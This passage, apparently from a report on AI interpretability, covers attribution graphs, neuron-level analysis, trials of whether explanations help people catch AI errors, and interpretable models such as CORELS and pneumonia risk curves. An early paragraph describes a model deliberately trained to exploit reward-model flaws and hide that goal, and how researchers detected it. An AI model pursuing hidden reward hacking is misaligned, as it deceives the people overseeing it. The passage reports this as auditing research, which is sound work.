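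Researchers draw the graph from the replacement model rather than the original, which is part of the difficulty. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. The correction terms correct the mismatches for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. Even when a replacement gives the right output, it may compute it differently from the original, so the interventions are essential.

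The method has still produced useful results. Anthropic had trained one model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its text, and to keep this aim secret. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they gave the model the same questions outside a conversation, the feature was active in one. One of the model's unwanted habits was adding a rhyme about the task after a poem. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance of that from about 48 to 12 per cent. But the researchers knew beforehand what kind of flaw to look for, and they caution that finding no problem with their method would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

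Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire joined Anthropic's in replicating and extending the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

### Amodei against Hendrycks

Researchers disagree about whether partial successes like these will ever add up to an understanding of whole models. In his 2025 essay, Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose faults in even very advanced models. Anthropic's own target was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that AI might become extremely powerful first, and urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability.

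The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued the opposite a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can hold in mind fills about a kilobyte. Hendrycks reasons that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation also leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. He thinks AI researchers should study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

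This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. Like Rudin's objection that a perfect post-hoc explanation would make the opaque model unnecessary, it does not rule out short explanations of single outputs, which can omit everything that played no part in the output. The finding about Texas takes one sentence, and interventions support it, although Claude 3.5 Haiku as a whole is as unreadable as before. Amodei's checkup for faults would not need a short summary of the model either, but it would have to cover the rare cases, and a method that succeeds on a quarter of prompts cannot be relied on to do that.

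Hendrycks also points to the field's record, including a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind's researchers spent months identifying the components behind a single task, and those components became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

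The usual simple method is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. This takes little effort and often works well if they know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder has to divide up everything in the activation without knowing which distinctions will matter, so it unsurprisingly does worse than a probe on tasks chosen in advance. Lindsey and colleagues argue for sparse autoencoders because the hard part is often guessing what a model might be doing. For example, a researcher who hadn't thought of parallel routes for addition would not have built a probe for them.

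Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, has since moved towards what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a safety task and judge a method by how much it helps with that task. Barez and colleagues contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which still aims to work out a complete mechanism. The pragmatic approach might give a lender a good way to detect discrimination, but it would not explain why a particular loan was refused.

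### A return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had abandoned single neurons too soon. He had helped establish the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts together. One famous piece of evidence was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Looking at the pictures again, he saw that they shared a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responded to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes had the opposite effect.

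Cammarata proposes, as an alternative to superposition, that a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things. In a language model, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of computer code and to some Bengali. After decoding the strings and translating the Bengali, he found that these were "pr" words too.

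Cammarata's main estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron in such a model can output positive or negative numbers, and he counts these two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, that about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

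In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models. Cammarata also had much better AI tools the second time, counted the poles separately, and accepted a main job with offshoots as a single job. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. Nanda thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that some of the examples still look like mixtures. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

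His more serious objection, which would hold even if every label were right, is that nobody can guarantee that a description of a neuron is complete. A neuron with a harmless meaning could combine with others to form something harmful. The unexplained share supports this concern, since 2 to 4 per cent of the two million poles in a million-neuron model is 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands. More fundamentally, knowing what every neuron responds to does not explain how the neurons work together.

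Other evidence supports the return to neurons as a starting point for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, chooses the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". They measured the model's preference for "are" over "is", kept a small set of neurons running normally, and fixed all the others at their average values. They scored the set as

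(preference with only the set running − preference with all neurons averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with all neurons averaged)

A score of 1 means the set alone reproduces the model's behaviour. About 200 neurons came close to this, roughly the same as the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed. Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured them after the layer had mixed their outputs together. Arora and colleagues also reproduced the chain from city to state to capital using neurons alone. Working with the model's own neurons avoids the replacement and its correction terms. But a circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily easy to read, so this result does not confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent.

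In June 2026, Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as a valuable tool. Much of the field's effort since 2023 has rested on the belief that neurons were the wrong thing to study. If that belief was mistaken, researchers can study the networks now in use more directly, without first building a replacement or waiting for models trained from the start to be readable.

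### From a circuit diagram to a reason

Suppose researchers could draw a complete, correct diagram of how the lender's model came to refuse the applicant. Amodei cites mortgage decisions as a case where opaque models can't be used because the law requires explanations. The diagram would remove an important obstacle by showing which facts the model used. If her postcode had influenced the decision, the diagram would show the path from postcode to refusal, even if the model's written reasons left it out.

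The applicant could not use the diagram herself. Even after Ameisen and colleagues remove the minor parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw graphs of little use until they built software for exploring them. With that software, a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt, and longer to test it. A lender that refuses thousands of people a month could not do this by hand for each of them.

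Someone would first have to connect the features to facts in her file. A feature might be active on her missed payments, a gap in her employment and the word "irregular", and a researcher might label it "unreliable borrower". That label is a guess about what the examples have in common, and it would be an insulting and useless reason to give in a letter. The letter has to name the missed payments. To check whether they contributed to the refusal, the lender could suppress the feature and see whether the refusal disappears, then delete the missed payments from the file and see whether the feature becomes inactive.

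She also could not learn directly from the diagram what to change, because an attribution graph describes one run of the model on one file. If she paid off her debt, her file would change, and the attention patterns and active features might change with it. The lender would still have to rerun the model on the altered file to see the effect.

A diagram would be most useful for finding the principal reasons, which American credit law requires and a counterfactual cannot supply. In the one-neuron network, SHAP has to divide the extra 0.10 between the debt and the missed payments. The diagram shows that this 0.10 comes from a neuron that is active only when both problems are present, so the lender can report the combination as a separate reason instead of dividing the 0.10.

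Even here, a person has to decide what to tell her. The formula contains everything about the decision, but a useful letter might read, "Your missed payments counted most, and they counted for more because you also have a large debt. Without the missed payments, we would have approved your loan." The network contains no such sentences, but whoever writes them can use the diagram to check that they are true.

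## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an AI system's advice, but they do much less to help people notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers know almost nothing about whether explanations help anyone get a decision reversed. Most experiments on these questions test explainability by adding reasons to a model's output, though one of the largest tested interpretability by showing people the model itself.

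### Four ways an explanation could help

Suppose the lender's loan officer sees a list of reasons next to the applicant's risk of 0.80. The reasons could do four different kinds of good, and researchers have to measure each one separately:

- Understanding: the officer can predict what the model will output for another applicant.
- Trust: she reports, usually on a questionnaire, that she has confidence in the model.
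- Appropriate reliance: she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.
- Contesting: the applicant, or someone acting for her, gets a mistaken refusal reversed.

Trust is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to the rest, since an officer who trusts the model completely will follow it even when it is wrong. Explanations also don't raise trust by much. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of systems that do not generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.20. They call this moderate, though explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations raised trust in several studies, but in others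 they slowed people down, added mental effort or left trust unchanged.

People who understand an AI system better can also rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that people could explore by chatting with an assistant. People relied on the AI too much, and the paper suggests this was partly because they understood it better and trusted it more.

### Do people catch the mistakes of a model they can read?

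*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 to the price, and others saw only its output. The model used two input variables for some people and eight for others. All versions gave the same prices for the apartments the researchers compared, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

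People who saw the two-variable formula predicted the model's output best, so interpretability did improve understanding. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-variable version as a black box, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's price than those who didn't,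 but their final estimates were less accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload kept people busy with the formula from noticing that the apartment was odd. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared.

These participants were members of the public who were new to the model, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a trained auditor given a week would find the bathroom problem. Rudin wants interpretable models to allow that sort of checking. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that a lender can publish a formula and rely on its loan officers to spot the bad cases.

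### Good reasons for bad advice

In the early studies that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their score.

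Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 per cent. The explanations didn't improve accuracy overall because people who saw them did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for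 themselves.

Bansal and colleagues replaced the machine-made highlights with ones chosen by a human expert, and accuracy did not improve significantly, so poor explanations were apparently not the main problem.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Doctors might be harder to mislead, since they know the subject and are used to questioning evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones, and half of them also saw heatmaps of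 the x-ray areas that had influenced the prediction.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A more faithful explanation method would not have helped them, because the heatmaps already exposed the fault.

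The heatmaps' apparent benefit with the biased models, 2.3 points before rounding, was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

Other trials with doctors also found that explanations added little to the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when a saliency map was added to the prediction, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for patient cases shown on a computer.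 An AI's suggestion changed what they prescribed, but listing the factors behind it did not increase its influence. How useful the doctors thought the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had affected them, so a hospital cannot rely on its staff's opinions to judge whether explanations work.

Explanations did improve performance in a much larger trial, in which 4,302 members of the public classified written radiology reports as normal or abnormal (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*). Explanations may help more when readers start with little medical knowledge and can check them against the words of the report, whereas a coloured patch on an x-ray gives a doctor less to check.

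### When a language model argues its case

People often get reasons from a language model without asking for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with a language model's answers, some of which came with justifications. These were arguments that the answer was correct, not accounts of how the model had reached it. The justifications raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. People agreed more with the wrong answers throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants rated the justifications on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 5.52 to those for right answers and 5.51 to those for wrong answers.

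More agreement isn't always harmful. In this experiment, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the model was wrong. If the same effects held elsewhere, the overall change with a model of accuracy *a* would be

11.0 × a − 4.6 × (1 − a)

Explanations improve people's overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 30 per cent of the time. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, people would score about 72 per cent with explanations and 63 per cent without, but they would score 90 per cent by accepting every answer. Explanations that work this way move people towards accepting answers automatically, yet a lender employs a loan officer partly to catch the 10 per cent that are wrong.

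Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy figures they published:

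| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not firmly support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full chain of thought judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly, the same as people who read the two-sided explanation. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a bigger trial.

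People also seem to judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

A loan officer may also know things that the model does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people use such knowledge. In their experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers for 40 rounds. In the last 20 rounds, participants saw a score for each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was hidden and 81.7 per cent when they saw it at length. The extra score improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, but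 by only 15.0 points with it. The gain may have been smaller partly because the reasoning had already raised accuracy slightly in the earlier rounds. The rise in agreement is harder to dismiss, because the AI's reasoning could not have included information about personality fit.

### Designs that do better

One popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price all 12 apartments before they learned that there was a model. This let the researchers measure how far each person moved towards it:

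weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees the model's $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, a weight of advice of 0.75. The weight was about the same for the simple visible model and the eight-variable black box. But people who saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the two earlier experiments. This is only a hint, because it compares different experiments, not groups assigned at random within one. Chen and colleagues' participants also decided first, and seeing the AI's reasoning still made them agree with it more. People who form their own judgement first may therefore still abandon it when they read a good argument.

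Sources helped more in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Links to outside material cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent. When people saw an explanation as well as the links, they agreed with 76.9 per cent of wrong answers. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which users of commercial chatbots cannot count on, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (69.7 per cent) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). A developer who makes a model's explanations more consistent may therefore remove one of the few warning signs that people notice.

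Bansal and colleagues tried giving reasons for the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure of its first. People agreed with the uncertain answers less, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt an answer still need a way to find a better one. Simple warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduce how much of an AI's bias people pick up. It also notes that policymakers rely heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, although researchers do not yet know what conditions make it effective.

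The more successful designs give people something to check besides the model's explanation. For example, a lender could ask its loan officer to record her view before she sees the model's output of 0.80, flag applicants who are unlike past borrowers, and link each reason to the document it came from.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experimenters need to know the right answer, so they choose tasks that have one. Chen and colleagues generated theirs with a formula. A loan officer learns whether an approved borrower repays, but she never finds out whether someone she refused would have. Her experience therefore will not correct a model that is too harsh on a certain kind of applicant.

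Mistakes are also far more common in these experiments than most deployers would tolerate. Half the answers that Palod and colleagues showed participants were wrong, and half the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study came from biased models. People who see an error once a month may be less alert than people who see one every few minutes, so the experiments may understate over-reliance. But they may also overstate it, because clinicians reading a case description cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which might expose a bad prediction.

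Practice and incentives differ as well. Chen and colleagues paid 7.5 cents for each correct decision and did not tell participants how they were doing. An officer who uses the same model for a year might learn its weaknesses, or she might stop reading the explanations. She may also expect more blame for a mistake made by overruling the model than for one made by following it. Chen and colleagues think experts could be more resistant to the AI's reasoning because they are confident in their own knowledge, or less resistant if that reasoning uses the jargon of their field.

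### Who uses explanations at work

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews with roughly 30 people from about 20 organisations and found that explanations went mainly to machine learning engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. Few organisations gave explanations to the people affected by the decisions. Engineers are also well placed to benefit because they can test what an explanation suggests by changing the model and running it again, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the newsgroup classifier.

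Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 language technology specialists between December 2023 and September 2024, and they gave a different motive. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs and win users' trust, and fewer mentioned debugging. One said explanations served "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Explainability had been a main requirement for seven of the specialists and an optional extra for five, while three said their projects had not considered it.

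Eleven of the 15 people interviewed said that the methods they used, most often SHAP and LIME, did not meet their needs. They had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good, and they found that an explanation clear to them could mean nothing to a client. They also reported that the usual methods become impractical with large language models. The sample is small, and the interviews mostly predate today's reasoning models. Still, reassurance is a worrying goal, because explanations tend to increase agreement with right and wrong answers alike.

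### Can a refused applicant use the reason?

There is very little evidence about the people whom decisions affect. In all the trials described here, participants advised on someone else's case or answered a quiz, and none had been refused a loan. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 user studies and summarised earlier reviews of how researchers evaluate explanations. The measures those reviews list include trust, satisfaction, understanding, fairness and task performance, but not whether anyone got a decision changed.

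Kim and colleagues' results give an indirect reason to worry that explanations may discourage people from challenging wrong decisions. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3 per cent of the time. With an explanation, the figure fell to 27.6 per cent. Asking a chatbot another question is very different from appealing against a lender's decision, but people do both because they suspect something is wrong.

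Counterfactual explanations are meant for this person, and being told that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt is plausibly more useful to her than a list of scores. Showing that such explanations work would take a different kind of trial. A lender could randomly give refused applicants a bare refusal, the principal reasons, or a counterfactual checked by its staff. A year later, it could compare how many in each group had reapplied and been accepted, and how many had found an error in their file and had it corrected.

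The lender would also need an independent review of a sample of refusals to find out which applicants should have appealed but didn't. Without that review, a letter that discouraged wrongly refused applicants from appealing would look like a success, because it would lead to fewer appeals and probably higher trust ratings.

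## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

An interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as ages, debts and blood pressures. In several well-known comparisons on such data, interpretable models tied with the best opaque models of their time. But for language, OpenAI's interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Interpretable image classifiers reportedly come close to ordinary ones, but that evidence comes mostly from the people who designed them.

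Accuracy is the main argument for opaque models, so these results show how much anyone gives up by insisting on interpretability.

### A chart without data

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for work on explainable AI and included a chart in which accuracy fell as models became easier to explain. Rudin, who dismisses the chart as "phony baloney" in lecture slides, points out that it wasn't based on data and that its axes had no units.

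Anyone drawing the chart from real results would have to choose which models to compare, and that choice could determine the outcome. Interpretability seems to reduce accuracy if a decision-tree method from 1984 is compared with a neural network from 2018. A researcher could also create an artificial trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until it was simple enough to read, because nobody builds good simple models that way.

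The idea of a trade-off persists despite criticism. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) include a diagram of the trade-off between interpretability and performance in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, but in the same paper they tell regulators that the two do not necessarily conflict.

The belief is partly true. A developer who allows only short lists of rules is searching a smaller set of models than one who allows anything, and the best model in the smaller set can match the best in the larger set but cannot beat it. However, developers never find the best model in the larger set, because they have a limited number of past cases, and a very flexible model can fit chance patterns in those cases that will not recur.

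Rudin's other objection is that the chart treats the data as fixed. A developer who can read a model may notice errors in the data, correct them and train the model again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, including accounts of cables dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate final models were simple. This is one researcher's account of her own project, but benchmarks on fixed data cannot measure the benefit it describes.

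### How to fit a short list of rules

CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list for predicting arrests, picks the list with the lowest score, which is the share of past cases it gets wrong plus λ for each rule. Suppose a list of two rules gets 35 per cent of cases wrong, and the developer considers adding a third rule and then a fourth:

| List | Share wrong | Score if λ = 0.01 | Score if λ = 0.005 |
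|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 0.350 | 0.370 | 0.360 |
| Plus a rule that cuts errors by 1.2 points | 0.338 | 0.368 | 0.353 |
| Plus another that cuts errors by 0.8 points | 0.330 | 0.370 | 0.350 |

With λ at 0.01, CORELS keeps the third rule but drops the fourth, because each rule must add at least 1 percentage point of accuracy and the fourth adds only 0.8. With λ at 0.005, the threshold is half a point, so it keeps both. By setting λ, the developer decides in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

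Finding the best list is the hard part. On the Florida data, CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", and these form about 25 billion different ordered lists of five. The algorithm saves work by discarding many lists at once. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, so later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes. If the best complete list so far scores 0.368, and the first three rules of an unfinished list already get 34 per cent of all cases wrong, no list that starts with those rules can score below 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, so CORELS discards them all.

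The algorithm in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) proves, once its search ends, that no other rule list it could have built from the same conditions has a better score on the training data. Older methods add one condition at a time and don't show how far their result is from the best one. The proof is meant to help developers find out whether a good transparent model exists before they turn to an opaque one.

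### Three rules against COMPAS

The three-rule list for Broward County uses only age, sex and prior offences, whereas COMPAS, the secret risk score used by the courts, is based on a questionnaire with more than 130 items. Angelino and colleagues compared the two on the records of 6,907 defendants. They split the records into ten groups and, for each group, tested a list fitted to the other nine.

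The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference of three or four defendants in a test group of 692, so the two were about equally accurate. Eight other methods, including logistic regression and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), did not differ significantly from the lists either.

The cut-off ages moved slightly from one group to the next, and in three of the ten runs the list had a fourth rule. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS returned the same list all ten times. It predicted an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three, and it was again about as accurate as COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports much the same result from a linear formula with two variables.

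Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six inputs, not 137, and that most of the questionnaire measures defendants' needs. Neither number is a good guide to the score's complexity. Several of the six inputs are subtotals, and by Rudin and colleagues' breakdown, each of the two COMPAS scores draws on 26 questionnaire items and two ages. Dressel and Farid replied, in a press article reposted by the AI Incident Database, that two variables do as well as COMPAS, however many it uses.

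equivant also suspects that Dressel and Farid tested their formula on the data they had used to build it, which would flatter it. That objection does not apply to the two-variable list from CORELS, since Angelino and colleagues tested it on people they had left out of the fitting. But those people came from the same county, and the list might do worse elsewhere.

The 66 per cent accuracy that both models reach is also less impressive than it sounds. About 46 per cent of the defendants in these records reoffended within two years, so a forecast that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54 per cent of the time. Even that baseline is too low. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the data, had wrongly kept 998 reoffenders whom it had not followed for a full two years. Without them, the reoffending rate falls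 from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, and the forecast that nobody reoffends is right 63.8 per cent of the time. Barenstein reports that the correction barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS, so COMPAS is only about two points more accurate than that forecast. The comparison shows that COMPAS has no accuracy advantage to justify its secrecy, but not that three rules are good enough to decide who goes to jail.

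Two variables are not always enough. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues gave logistic regression ten more facts about each offender, including work and drug use. The model became better at ranking people by risk, and it was still a formula that a statistician could read. In one group where 9 per cent reoffended, the half it ranked as riskiest contained 80 per cent of the reoffenders. The equivalent figures were 74 per cent for an established checklist and 58 per cent for human volunteers.

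The rule lists were interpretable but still had the racial disparity that had made COMPAS notorious, wrongly flagging black defendants more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this happened because the black defendants in the records were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). CORELS never chose a rule about race, even when race was available as a condition. Because a critic can see all three rules, they can at least point to the one about prior offences and argue for removing it.

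### A pneumonia model that doctors could correct

In the mid-1990s, American healthcare researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A hospital that followed this rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

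The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead. On one set of patients, logistic regression was much less accurate. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. The neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

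In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model. Logistic regression multiplies each input variable by a fixed weight. Their model replaces the weight with a curve, and adds terms for a few pairs of variables that matter in combination:

total = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

The total then becomes a probability in the same way as in logistic regression. Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which doctors can look at as a graph, and each g is a coloured grid. The pneumonia model had 56 of these terms, 46 for single variables and ten for pairs. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

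| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, another opaque method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model came first on one task and missed first place by 0.0002 on the other. This does not prove that it would have closed the widest gap from the 1990s, because Caruana and colleagues used a different set of pneumonia patients. On that set, the old neural network had led logistic regression by only about 0.02. The readmission data also had thousands of variables, too many for anyone to look through every graph.

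The asthma pattern appeared again on the second graph, and the doctors could delete or redraw it. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk than average, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier, more aggressive care. According to a later conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rules contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so the original researchers had no way to see those problems.

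No accuracy test would have caught this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, and a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk scored better. Correcting the mistake would, if anything, lower the model's AUC. An opaque model that scores one or two points higher on past data therefore may not do better with real patients.

The volunteers who priced apartments were worse at spotting a model's mistakes when they could see its formula. But they were new to the model, while the pneumonia researchers were studying theirs to decide whether it was safe to use.

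### Why accurate simple models may be common

Rudin offers a general reason to expect results like these. The Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, is the set of all models that are almost as good as the best one:

R(ε) = all models f for which loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

The loss is whatever measure of error the developer uses, and ε is the extra error she will tolerate. If the best model gets 33 per cent of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 34 per cent wrong.

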